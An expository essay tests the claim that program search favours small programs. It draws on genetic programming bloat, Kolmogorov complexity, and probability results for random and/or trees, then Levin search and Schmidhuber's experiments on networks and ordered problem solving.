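# Why program search tends to find small programs, and when it finds large ones

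## The claim, and what "small" and "inefficient" mean for a program

Program search is an automatic procedure that generates candidate computer programs, tests each on a task and keeps the ones that do well. The candidates may be pieces of code, which the procedure lists in order or varies at random. They may also be neural networks, since a network with fixed parameters is a program and training searches for good parameters. A common view is that these searches find compact programs and almost never huge ones that do a simple job in a roundabout way.

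Ruffini (2016) argues for this view in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, a technical note on neural networks and the brain. A trained network can perform very well and still be inefficient. It might contain lengthy code that writes and erases a billion random digits before giving the right answer, or nodes that contribute nothing to the result. Ruffini questions how training could find such a program among all the others of that size. He asks the reader to imagine breeding programs for a task that has a simple solution, starting with small programs that combine into larger ones with each generation. He argues that this search will never find the large, wasteful program, because smaller solutions are available and the space of programs quickly becomes huge as size grows. He adds that this kind of growth will produce hierarchies and power laws, and that scarce memory, energy and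 time favor simple programs.

He offers no proof of any of this. The central step rests on the words "It is fairly clear". For the hierarchies and power laws he cites only Ravasz and Barabási, in *Hierarchical organization in complex networks*, who measured networks of film actors, synonyms, web pages and internet domains, and did not study program search. That is fair enough for a discussion section, but the argument runs together several claims that could be true or false independently:

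1. The number of programs rises so fast with length that a search has little chance of hitting a large, wasteful one.
2. If a task has a small solution, a search that starts from small programs will reach it before it reaches a large one.
3. Breeding programs for performance is a search of that kind.
4. Programs that grow by joining smaller programs develop hierarchies and power laws.
5. Limits on memory, energy and time favour simple programs.

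All of them also depend on Ruffini's starting assumption that a simple solution exists. To test any of them, one has to know what "simple" and "wasteful" mean, because each can mean more than one thing here.

### Programs, functions and scores

A program is a list of instructions, and its function is the output it produces for each possible input. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) uses a language small enough to describe in full. A program receives three inputs, each true or false, and produces one output. Each instruction takes two stored values, combines them with AND, OR, NAND or NOR (the last two are the negations of the first two), and puts the result in one of two memory slots, called working registers. This allows 200 different instructions. Each program has exactly six instructions, so there are 200^6, or 6.4 × 10^13,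 possible programs.

Three true-or-false inputs have eight combinations, and a function assigns true or false to each, so there are only 2^8 = 256 functions. On average, 250 billion programs compute each function.

A search also needs a score. Hu and colleagues count how many of the eight outputs a program gets wrong, so 0 is perfect. If the target is "all three inputs are true", a program that always outputs FALSE is wrong for one combination of inputs and scores 1. Two programs that compute the same function always get the same score, even if one is less efficient. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) lists evolutionary methods among the many that get information about a candidate only from its score. Such a search does not directly favor the more efficient program. If it finds one anyway, the cause is something else, such as the order in which it tried programs, the number of programs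 of each kind, or a limit on resources.

Order matters most in a smallest-first search, which tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until one gets a perfect score. If every program in the language halts, no correct program is shorter than the one this search finds.

Genetic programming, which is evolutionary search applied to programs, evaluates a population of candidates, keeps the best, combines them to form the next generation and may add random mutations (*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, 2023). Unlike smallest-first search, it has no step that makes it try short programs before long ones. Ruffini describes breeding programs but draws a conclusion that is certain only for smallest-first search, so the third claim on the list needs its own evidence.

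### One function, three programs

For example, a short loop can compute the parity of 10 bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

```
p = 0
for each of the 10 bits b:
    p = p XOR b
output p
```

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so p flips each time the loop meets a 1.

If we add 1,000 instructions that do arithmetic on another variable, q, that never affects the output, the padded program gives the same answers as before. A lookup table that lists the answer for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs also gives these answers, but it contains no rule.

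| | Loop | Padded loop | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written length | 4 instructions | 1,004 instructions | 1,024 entries |
| Effective length | 4 instructions | 4 instructions | 1,024 entries |
| Complexity of the function | the same | the same | the same |
| Work for one input | 10 passes through the loop | 10 passes and 1,000 useless steps | one lookup |

Written length counts everything in the program, including useless code. Every function has a shortest program but no longest one because, as *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* points out, it is always possible to add more useless code. This complicates Ruffini's first claim, because there are many large programs but also many large programs that are correct.

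Effective length counts only the instructions that influence the output. Researchers in the field call the rest introns, a term borrowed from genetics and used this way in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025). The padded loop is long as written but has a short effective length. The table is long by both measures, since deleting any entry leaves one input without an answer.

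The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so it doesn't depend on which program one has in hand. A program can have no useless instructions and still be longer than this minimum. Hu and colleagues give a three-instruction example in their language, which computes R2 AND R3, combines the result with R1 by OR, then combines that with R3 by AND. Every instruction affects the output, so removing dead code would not shorten the program. Yet the function it computes is "R3, and at least one of R1 and R2", which takes only two instructions.

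### The shortest program, and in which language

Kolmogorov complexity is usually defined for strings of bits, as the length of the shortest program that prints the string and halts. The program is written in a universal language, one that can express any computation. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the standard contrast. A string of n repetitions of 01 can be described as "n repetitions of 01", and the length of that description grows only as about log2(n), while an irregular string such as 011001011010110101 may have no description much shorter than itself.

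The definition also applies to functions with finitely many inputs, because we can write out all their outputs in order as a string. For 10-bit parity, this string has 1,024 bits and begins 0110100110010110. It looks irregular, but a few lines of code can print all of it, so an irregular appearance is poor evidence of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so, as Silva notes, no general procedure can certify that a program is the shortest. Ruffini mentions that if a language allows loops of fixed length but no open-ended ones, every program halts, and complexity within that language becomes computable. However, a richer language may have a shorter program for the same function.

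The choice of language matters in universal languages too, though there is a limit to how much. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, states that for two such languages, say LISP and Python, there is a constant c with

|K_LISP(x) − K_Python(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other. Putting a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of a LISP program gives a Python program that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says this constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

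A string of 1,024 bits is probably too short for the choice of language to be negligible. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), and hundreds of bits is a large part of the parity table. If the language need not be reasonable, any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) observes. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to build such a machine by taking an ordinary language and adding the rule that one very short program stands for some long program of your choice. The program for an arbitrary table of 1,024 random answers could then be a single symbol.

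Less contrived languages also differ in how many instructions they need for the same function. The language of Hu and colleagues, extended to ten inputs, would have no loops and no XOR. Three of its instructions make an XOR (OR, NAND, then AND of the two results), and parity of ten bits needs nine XORs, so this construction takes 27 instructions where the loop took four. Parity is still far simpler than a 1,024-entry table, but small differences in complexity between two functions may be due more to the language than to the functions.

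### What counts as inefficient

The most obvious kind of waste is useless code, as in the padded loop. A short program can also be wasteful if it takes a long time to run. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes a very short program that calculates the first two quadrillion digits of π, erases half of them and stops, which takes an enormous amount of time. Ruffini's program that writes and erases a billion random digits could be wasteful in either way. It is long if the code contains the digits, but short and slow if a few lines generate something like random digits. An argument about the number of large programs doesn't apply to the short version.

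The parity table, an example of rote listing, wastes space even though it has no useless entries. It is also the fastest of the three programs, with one lookup per input. The claim about scarce resources therefore depends on which resource is scarce, because a tight limit on memory favours the loop, while a tight limit on time could favour the table.

The table has another weakness when the score covers only some of the inputs. Hu and colleagues can test all eight of their inputs, but most tasks are tested on a sample. If a test uses 700 of the 1,024 inputs, a table with only those 700 answers gets the same perfect score as the loop, even though it has no answers for the other 324 and so computes a different function.

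Listing every output is sometimes close to the shortest option. There are 2^1,024 functions from ten bits to one bit and far fewer short programs, so most of these functions have no program much shorter than the table. Ruffini calls such functions shallow and says that they require a lookup table. His argument does not apply to them, since no smaller solution is available.

Ruffini also proposes measuring a network's efficiency by dividing the complexity of the function it computes by the length of the network's shortest description. A value near 0 means waste, and 1 is the best possible. Oddly, only irregular waste, such as stored random digits, lowers the value much. A thousand copies of one useless instruction hardly lower it, because they have a short description, "repeat this a thousand times". The parity table also has a short description, because the loop can print it. Counting a program's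 instructions is a better way to judge how much memory it takes up or how hard it is to read.

### Simple functions in swollen programs

Genetic programming should be a good test of Ruffini's argument because it is very close to the search he asks the reader to imagine. Some of its results support the argument and others count against it. Hu and colleagues find that fewer programs compute the more complex functions, and that evolution has more trouble discovering those functions. *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions* (Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa, 2024) reports that the number of programs for a function falls exponentially with the function's complexity.

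But genetic programming is also notorious for bloat, which *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) describes as program size increasing even after training scores have stopped improving. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved formulas for five real-world prediction tasks without limiting their depth. The formulas grew quickly after the first generation or two. Banzhaf and Bakurov then replaced each part of a formula with the smallest part that gave the same outputs on the training data, such as 3 × X for X + X + X. The simplified formulas were two to three times shorter than the originals.

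The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the complexity of the function and the second mostly concerns the length of the written program. A search can find a simple function but express it in an unnecessarily long program. This doesn't fully explain what Banzhaf and Bakurov saw, because the stripped-down formulas also grew over the generations, though more slowly.

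## How many programs there are of each length, and how many of them are correct

Ruffini's argument starts from the fact that the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Hu and colleagues used 200 instructions, so there are 200 programs of one instruction, 200² = 40,000 of two, and 200^L of L instructions. Even at six instructions there are too many programs to check them all, so the researchers used random samples.

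Many genetic programming systems use trees instead of lists of instructions, and the number of trees grows in much the same way. And/or trees are the easiest to count. Each leaf holds a literal, meaning a variable or its negation, and each internal node joins its two branches with AND or OR. Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues (2003), in *And/Or trees revisited*, give the number of trees with m internal nodes and n variables as

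2^m × (2n)^(m+1) × C_m, where C_m = (2m)! / (m! (m+1)!).

A binary tree with m internal nodes can have C_m shapes, where C_m is the mth Catalan number. Each internal node can be AND or OR, and each of the m + 1 leaves can hold any of the 2n literals. When m is large, adding one internal node multiplies the number of possible trees by nearly 16n, which is 48 for three variables.

| Instructions, or internal nodes | Programs with 200 possible instructions | And/or trees with three variables |
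|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 1,728 |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^15 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^46 | 1.5 × 10^32 |

Whether a search will miss large, wasteful programs depends on both these totals and how many programs of each length are correct. The number of correct programs also grows with length.

### Padding a correct program

Take again the function "R3, and at least one of R1 and R2". Its two-instruction program in the language of Hu and colleagues is:

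```
R0 = R1 OR R2
R0 = R3 AND R0
```

R0 is the output register. The other working register is R4, and 100 of the 200 instructions write to it. We can add any four of those to the end of the program without changing R0, so this one program yields 100^4 = 100 million correct programs of six instructions. The same is true of any correct two-instruction program.

There are more correct programs at the longer length, but they make up a smaller share of all programs. This program is one of 40,000 programs of length two, while its padded versions make up one in 640,000 programs of length six. This kind of padding halves the share with each added instruction. If there were no other way to waste instructions, long correct programs would be hard to find.

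Padding can also go at the front. The program above doesn't read R0 until it has written to it, and no instruction can overwrite the inputs R1, R2 and R3, so whatever comes before these two lines has no effect and any of the 200 instructions can serve as padding. That gives 200^(L−2) correct programs of length L, or exactly one in 40,000 at every length. Seven other two-instruction programs do the same job, because the OR can write its result to R4 instead and the operands of either instruction can be swapped. All eight together bring the share to one in 5,000.

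Someone drawing programs at random would need at most 5,000 tries on average to find a correct one, whether the programs had six instructions or 600. There are far more possible programs at 600 instructions, but this doesn't make the search longer, because the number of correct programs grows as fast as the number of incorrect ones. A correct program of 600 instructions found this way would almost certainly be full of useless code.

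Evolutionary search does not draw programs independently at random, so the size of the space might affect its difficulty differently. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) compares the median number of generations needed to evolve a working program with the density of working programs among all possible programs. In two program-like systems, the number of generations was roughly proportional to 1/√density. Under that relation, a hundredfold fall in density makes the search take ten times as many generations, while enlarging the space at the same density does not lengthen it. The result covers only two systems, but it is consistent with the share of working programs mattering more than the total number of programs.

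### What happens to the share in longer programs

The one-in-5,000 figure is a guaranteed minimum for one easy function. Langdon and Poli (1998) looked at programs more generally in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, using trees made of three true-or-false inputs and the operators AND, OR, NAND and NOR. They measured a tree's length by counting all its nodes. They evaluated every tree of up to 13 nodes, and 10 million random trees at each longer length they sampled. Since a program's function determines its score on any target, they used the same trees to test all 256 possible targets.

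Below a certain length, no tree computes a given function. Above it, the proportion of trees that compute the function rises quickly and then levels off. For easy functions, this proportion is high among very short trees, falls as the trees get longer, and then also levels off. Once the proportion has leveled off, the number of correct trees grows exponentially with length, as the total does.

The share of programs that are correct can stay level as length increases and still be tiny. Langdon and Poli also tried parity with six inputs, which has 64 cases to get right. About 90% of random trees got exactly 32 right, compared with only about 10% of functions drawn at random, probably because many trees ignore at least one input. Changing an ignored input leaves the output the same but reverses the parity, so the tree is right in exactly one of the two cases. Among 10 million trees per length,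 the best got 37 cases right. The task was hard because the trees lacked a suitable operator. Allowing longer trees did not help, but once XOR was available, fully correct trees became common enough to measure.

Langdon, in slides for a tutorial on genetic programming, extends the comparison to other kinds of task. One is regression, where the program is a formula that should match a sixth-degree polynomial. Another is the artificial ant, where the program must guide an ant along a twisting trail of 89 food pellets on a 32 × 32 grid. The program can move the ant, turn it left or right, check for food ahead, and run two or three subprograms in sequence. For these tasks too, the distribution of scores changes little once programs are long enough.

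Langdon measures search effort by the number of programs tested. For random search on the ant problem, this is 400,000 with programs of 18 nodes, 1.2 million with 25, 2.7 million with 50 and 4.7 million with 500. Short programs do have an advantage, since the search needs about 12 times as many tests at 500 nodes as at 18, but the number of possible programs rises by hundreds of orders of magnitude over the same range. Langdon and Poli likewise report that the density of the best solutions to the ant problem changes only slowly with program size.

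The pattern is less certain for programs with loops. The Boolean trees cannot loop, and neither can the programs of Hu and colleagues. In *Scaling of program fitness spaces*, Langdon (1999) extended the work to a wider range of problems, but had run only limited experiments with iteration and side effects. Langdon said just that these suggest a similar result.

### Why the share settles, and when it falls to zero

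For programs that are lists of instructions, the distribution of outputs approaches a limit as the programs get longer. Langdon proved this by treating the execution of a random program as a Markov process, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The state here is the contents of the machine's memory.

His example is a machine with two one-bit registers and eight instructions. Each instruction takes the AND, NAND, OR or NOR of the two registers and writes the result into one of them. If both registers start at 0, the probability that both are 0 is 1/2 after one random instruction, 3/8 after two and 5/16 after three. It approaches 1/4, and the remaining gap halves with every instruction. The probabilities of the other three states also approach 1/4. The gap closes at different rates on different machines, depending on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of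 transition probabilities, which is 1/2 in this example. This eigenvalue determines how long programs must be before the distribution is close to its limit. On some machines, this length grows exponentially with the size of the memory.

The same reasoning applies to functions if one follows the contents of memory for every possible input at once. But on this machine the program can overwrite its inputs, and once two inputs have led to the same memory contents, no later instruction can separate them. A long random program therefore keeps losing information until its output no longer depends on the input. According to *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs*, 90% of programs on random or average computers with n input bits and N bits of memory compute constants by a length of about 1.6 × n × 2^N instructions. With 3 input bits and 5 bits of memory, that is roughly 150 instructions.

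In some languages, then, the share of correct programs does go to zero for any task that needs the input, which gives Ruffini's first claim some support. Even in these languages, the number of correct programs keeps rising. In the two-register machine, half of the instructions write to the register that is not the output, so they can still be added to the end of a correct program without changing its output. Langdon notes that protecting the inputs makes linear programs behave like trees, and the language of Hu and colleagues protects its inputs.

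Reversible machines are at the other extreme. Every instruction on such a machine can be undone, so the program never loses information. For large reversible machines, Langdon gives a limit in which every function the machine can compute is equally likely. Whether long random programs tend to compute something simple therefore depends on the language. The best-studied language in which they do is that of and/or trees.

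### Which functions large random trees compute

Suppose we choose a tree at random from all and/or trees of a given size over n variables. Lefmann and Savický proved that, for fixed n, the probability that the tree computes a given function f approaches a positive limit P(f) as the trees get larger.

A version of the padding argument shows why P(f) is not zero. Suppose a small tree computes f. We can join it by AND to a branch of the form "x OR (NOT x OR anything)". That branch is always true, so the whole tree still computes f, and "anything" can be a tree of any size. With two variables and f = x1 AND x2, this construction has four fixed internal nodes. Each internal node multiplies the number of trees by about 32, so this form alone accounts for about one in 32^4 large trees, or one in a million. The actual share is much higher, 3.8%, because there are many other ways to pad.

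The 3.8% comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who worked out the limit exactly for one and two variables and numerically for three. With two variables, 42% of large random trees compute a constant, 27% compute a single literal, and about 31% compute the AND or OR of two literals. Less than 0.5% compute XOR or its negation. The table gives some of their results for three variables. A function's complexity there is the number of leaves in its smallest tree, which is always one more than the number of internal nodes.

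| Kind of function | Leaves in the smallest tree | Number of such functions | Share of each | Share together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true, always false | 2 | 2 | 0.165 | 33% |
| One literal | 1 | 6 | 0.0314 | 19% |
| AND or OR of two literals | 2 | 24 | 0.00995 | 24% |
| AND or OR of three literals | 3 | 16 | 0.00768 | 12% |
| Mixed, such as (x1 AND x2) OR x3 | 3 | 48 | 0.00211 | 10% |
| XOR of two variables, or its negation | 4 | 6 | 0.00019 | 0.1% |
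| Parity of all three, or its negation | 10 | 2 | 0.00000008 | 0.00002% |

"Always true" is about two million times as common as parity. If all 256 functions were equally likely, each would have a share of 0.0039. Complexity doesn't explain every difference in frequency. A constant is five times as common as a literal, even though the literal has a smaller tree. The AND of three literals is more than three times as common as a mixed function with the same number of leaves.

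For more variables, exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because n variables have 2^(2^n) functions. Lefmann and Savický gave general bounds, and Chauvin and colleagues tightened the upper one. If ℓ(f) is the number of leaves in the smallest tree for f, then

(1/4) × (1/(8n))^ℓ(f) ≤ P(f) ≤ (1 + O(1/n)) × exp(−c × ℓ(f)/n²)

for some positive constant c. Lefmann and Savický had n³ where the upper bound now has n². The two sides are still very far apart. With ten variables and ℓ(f) = 10, the lower bound is about 2 × 10^−20, while the main factor of the upper bound is exp(−c/10), which is close to 1 unless c is large. These bounds prove that no function disappears from the space of large trees, but they say little about how much rarer a moderately complex function is than a simple one.

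Kozik (2008), in *Subcritical pattern languages for and/or trees*, found the rate for a fixed function as the number of variables grows. For every function f that isn't constant, he proved that P(f) is of order

1/n^(ℓ(f)+1).

The exponent counts the coincidences needed for a random tree to compute f. Each of the ℓ(f) leaves in the smallest tree for f must hold one particular variable, which happens with a probability of order 1/n. The extra 1 is there because cancelling the rest of a huge tree takes another coincidence, such as x and NOT x landing in the right places. Kozik also shows that most trees that are always true have essentially the form "x OR NOT x OR anything", the same form used as padding above.

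For x1 AND x2, the smallest tree has two leaves, so the probability is of order 1/n³. XOR needs four leaves, as in (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2), so its probability is of order 1/n⁵. AND is therefore more probable than XOR by a factor that grows like n². In the exact results, this factor is already 17 with two variables and 52 with three.

In Kozik's result, the trees first become infinitely large while n stays the same, and then n grows, so these figures are not a formula for real programs. For example, they don't give the share among trees of 50 leaves with 1,000 variables. The constant in front of 1/n^(ℓ(f)+1) also depends on f, so two functions of equal complexity can differ in probability by a large factor. The function f has to stay the same as n grows, so the result doesn't cover "parity of all n inputs", which is a different function for each n.

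Some of the details depend on how one measures size. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) counts all the nodes of a tree and lets a node have two or more branches. The probability of a function f is then of order 1/n^L(f), where L(f) is its complexity measured in this way. AND has complexity 3 and XOR has complexity 7, so the ratio of their probabilities grows like n⁴ instead of n². The share of constant functions shrinks as n grows in Kozik's setting, but here it stays above a fixed level, because a typical large tree has about √n leaves attached directly to its root. With that many leaves, a variable and its negation appear together fairly often, which makes the whole tree constant.

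The link between probability and simplicity is still the same in both versions, and it isn't limited to AND and OR. In *The fraction of large random trees representing a given Boolean function* (2011), Fournier, Gardy and colleagues derived a similar relation for formulas whose only operator is implication. Choosing a function at random, instead of a tree, usually gives a complex function when n is large. Riordan and Shannon showed in the 1940s that almost every function of n variables then has exponential complexity. Together, these complex functions account for only a very small part of the space of trees.

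### Why the shape of the tree matters

All the and/or results so far assume that every tree of a given size is equally likely. Most such trees are lopsided. In about half of the large ones, at least one branch of the root is a single leaf, so one input strongly influences the output. If the root is an AND and that input is false, the output is false regardless of the rest of the tree.

In a balanced tree, every leaf is equally far from the root, so no input has this kind of influence. Take two inputs to the whole function that differ in every variable, and let q be the probability that a random branch gives them different outputs. For a node that joins two such branches by AND or OR, the probability is q − q²/2, which is smaller than q because one branch can mask a difference in the other. Starting from q = 1 at the leaves, the probability falls to 0.5, then 0.375, then 0.305, and approaches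 zero. Since there are only finitely many inputs, a deep enough tree will almost certainly give all of them the same output.

Broutin and Mailler (2018) prove in *And/Or trees* that if a kind of tree has its nearest leaf further and further from the root as the tree grows, then in the limit half of these trees are always true and half are always false. One example is random binary search trees, which are built by inserting numbers in random order. In a tree of size n, the nearest leaf is at a depth of about 0.37 × ln(n), which is only about five levels for a million nodes.

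Programs of a practical size can be far from this limit, because the approach to it can be extremely slow. In a balanced tree with ten levels of operators and 1,024 leaves, q is still about 14%, and it takes a hundred levels to bring it down to 2%. This helps to explain why a result of Langdon and Poli appears to contradict the theorem. They found that three-input parity was more common in full trees, their name for balanced ones, than in trees of all shapes. Constants were more common too, making up 35% of full trees with six inputs but about 18% of all trees. Their largest full trees had 4,095 nodes, which is only 11 levels of operators, while the theorem describes what remains when the depth has no limit.

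Broutin and Mailler used Ford's alpha tree to test whether non-constant functions survive only because all shapes are assumed to be equally likely. The tree grows one leaf at a time. At each step one picks an edge at random, puts a new node in the middle of it and attaches a new leaf there. Edges that lead to a leaf have weight 1 − α and all others have weight α. With α = 0 the result is a random binary search tree, and with α = 1/2 it is a tree drawn uniformly from all shapes. Larger values tend to produce long, thin trees.

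They proved that Kozik's rate holds for 0 < α ≤ 1. Only the binary search tree, at α = 0, gives nothing but constants. So the bias towards simple functions does not depend on choosing shapes uniformly, and it also appears in trees that grow by small additions. But no score guides this growth, so the theorem describes what random assembly produces, not what evolution would select.

Suppose a search draws at random from all programs of up to 20 instructions in the language of Hu and colleagues. About 99.5% of those programs have the full 20 instructions. If the share of programs that are correct has levelled off by that length, about 99.5% of the correct ones have 20 instructions too. The search would typically return a long program for a simple function, which is very close to what Ruffini says a search will never find. His point about the number of programs does apply to any particular long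 program, and to functions such as parity that are rare at every length. But it can't explain why a search would find short programs when most correct ones are long. To find short ones, the search must try them first or favor them in some other way.

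## Searching from short programs to long ones

The most direct way to get a short program is to try short programs first. The simplest search of this kind, plain enumeration, returns a shortest correct program. That program can't contain a useless instruction, because deleting it would leave a shorter correct program, which the search would already have found.

For the earlier example, "R3, and at least one of R1 and R2" in the language of Hu and colleagues, enumeration first tests the 200 one-instruction programs, which all fail. It then moves on to the 40,000 two-instruction programs, at least eight of which are correct. If it tests those in random order, it needs at most about 4,600 tests on average. Drawing 600-instruction programs at random takes about as many tests, at most 5,000, but almost always returns a program full of useless code. In this example, the search order determines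 the length of the program found but has little effect on the number of tests.

If the shortest correct program has ten instructions, enumeration may have to go through 10^23 programs to find it. The program it returns is also guaranteed to be correct only on the tests. If every test of a parity program has an odd number of 1s, the search will return a program that always outputs 1. When enumeration returns a wrong program, that program tends to be too simple, unlike a table of the tested inputs, which is too long and gives no output for any others.

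Plain enumeration also fails in languages with open-ended loops, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A search that waits for each program to finish before trying the next will get stuck on the first one that never halts.

### Giving every program a share of the time

Levin search, named after Leonid Levin, gets around this by running all programs side by side. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, starts with two algorithms. If we run each at half speed, we have an answer in at most twice the time the faster one needs. With infinitely many programs, the shares of computing time can't all be equal, so Levin search gives a program of l bits a share of 2^(−l). These shares add up to at most 1, provided no program is the beginning of another.

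This is easier to carry out in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of l bits from the start for at most 2^(i−l) steps. It tests the results and, if none is correct, moves on to the next phase, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

| Phase | Steps for a 5-bit program | Steps for a 10-bit program | Steps for a 20-bit program | Steps for a 40-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
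| 10 | 32 | 1 | none | none |
| 20 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 1 | none |
| 40 | 3.4 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 47 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 128 |

Suppose a task has two solutions, a 20-bit program that needs a million steps and a 40-bit program that needs only 100. The 20-bit program finishes in phase 40. Although the 40-bit program needs far fewer steps, it would not finish until phase 47, by which time the search would have done over 100 times as much work.

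The total cost follows from the shares. Since they add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to that point take less than twice as many. A program p with length |p| and running time t(p) finishes in the first phase where 2^(i−|p|) is at least t(p). The whole search therefore takes fewer than

4 × 2^|p| × t(p) steps,

where t(p) includes the time needed to check the answer. For the 20-bit program, 2^|p| × t(p) is about 10^12, and for the 40-bit program it is about 10^14. For a lookup table of 1,000 bits it is at least 10^301, even if the table gives its answer in a single step.

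Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, is the smallest value of

|p| + log2 t(p)

over all programs p that produce the required output. The 20-bit program has a value of 39.9 and the 40-bit program has 46.6. One extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time, so the search finds programs that are cheap overall, and they are not always the shortest. If the task also had a 15-bit solution that took a billion steps, its value would be 44.9 and the search would return the 20-bit program first.

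This gives a more precise answer to Ruffini's example of a program that writes and erases a billion random digits. If the code contains the digits, it is over a billion bits long and Levin search has no chance of reaching it. If a few lines generate the digits, the waste adds only a few instructions to the program and a billion steps to its running time, and those steps add about 30 to the value. Levin search penalizes both wasted code and wasted time, but it penalizes wasted time far less.

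Levin announced the method in a two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), he states that trying candidate answers in order of Kt, given the problem, solves any search problem where a fast program can check a proposed answer, and does so as fast as possible up to a constant factor. Ordering candidates by program length alone lacks this guarantee, because a short program can take exponentially long to find its answer.

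*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that Kt of a string w is at most |w| + log|w| plus a constant, because a program can contain w itself. For most functions from ten bits to one bit, the table of 1,024 answers is close to the best program, so the search would need something like 2^1,024 steps and in practice returns nothing. Smallest-first searches don't end in huge programs partly because they run out of time before reaching any.

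### Short programs that write the weights of a network

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied Levin's idea to neural networks. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), he searched for short programs that print a network's weights, instead of adjusting the weights directly. In *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Piepenbrock and Brugman repeated two of the experiments and published the details.

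The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In the first task the network must count how many inputs are 1, which requires every weight to be 1. The search uses three training examples, which give only three equations for 100 unknown weights. Infinitely many settings of the weights therefore fit the examples, and most of those settings fail on new inputs.

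The language has 13 instructions, written as numbers. One of the two solutions the search found is 1, 0, 2, 0. The 1 means "output the contents of a memory cell", and the 0 after it is the address of the cell. The 2 means "jump", and the last 0 is the address to jump to. The program is stored in memory from cell 0 onwards, so cell 0 contains 1. The program outputs this 1 as the first weight, jumps back, outputs it again as the second weight, and continues until it has filled in all 100 weights, which takes 201 steps.

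The second task is to add up the positions of the inputs that are on, so the first weight must be 1, the second must be 2, and so on. The search found an eight-number program after trying 16,733 programs. The program sets aside a memory cell, adds 1 to it, prints it, and jumps back to the addition.

Every solution Piepenbrock and Brugman found in these experiments worked on all inputs, although the search used only three examples. A program that printed 100 unrelated weights with a separate instruction for each would need about 200 numbers, and the search stopped long before reaching programs of that length. This is the effect Ruffini describes, but the tasks were easy cases for it because the correct weights follow a pattern that a few instructions can express. Schmidhuber claimed an advantage over other training methods only for "certain toy problems".

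Schmidhuber's paper reports a slightly different program for the second task. It jumps back to its first instruction instead of to the addition, so it sets aside a new memory cell on every pass and uses 100 cells where one would do. Both programs are eight numbers long, so ordering by length doesn't favor the one that uses less memory. Piepenbrock and Brugman's search didn't find the 100-cell version because they had capped the memory at ten cells to save time.

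Their search was also closer to plain enumeration than to the scheme in the table above, because it gave each new program 512 steps from the start. Schmidhuber's original search picked programs and time limits at random, with short, fast programs more likely, but he reported very similar results with systematic enumeration.

### Building on earlier solutions

Levin search starts from scratch with every task. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a version that works through a series of tasks and keeps the solutions it finds. It multiplies the probabilities of a program's instructions to get the program's probability, and limits the program's running time in proportion. When a new task arrives, it spends half its time extending the latest successful program and half trying new programs, which can copy earlier solutions or make those solutions' instructions more probable.

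The language had 73 instructions. In the first 30 tasks, with n going from 1 to 30, a program had to write n 1s followed by n 2s and still solve all the smaller cases.

| Case solved | Time since the start | Program |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | under a second | 2 instructions |
| n = 2 | about 10 seconds | the same program, extended to 6 |
| n = 3 | about 1 minute | extended to 11 |
| n = 4 | under an hour | extended to about 19 |
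| n = 5 | a few minutes later | extended to about 25 |
| n = 6 | about 0.3 days | a new program of 5 instructions |
| n = 7 to 30 | 20 milliseconds later | the same 5 instructions |

The five-instruction program calls itself and works for every n, so it could have been used from n = 1. Instead, for several hours the search kept adding patches to code that covered only the cases so far. Patching took less search time until n = 6, because each patch had to solve only one new case, while a new program had to solve all the cases so far.

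This matters for Ruffini's argument because the search provably divides its time near-optimally and strongly favours probable programs, yet it still produced a long, piecemeal program when a much shorter one was available. A search that can extend its earlier solutions may therefore pass through large programs on the way to a small one. If the tasks stop too soon, it will end with a large program, as it would have here if n = 5 had been the last task.

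The next 30 tasks came from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. No search through sequences of moves could find a solution that long, but a short program that calls itself can generate the whole sequence. Before the search had trained on the 1s and 2s, it could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

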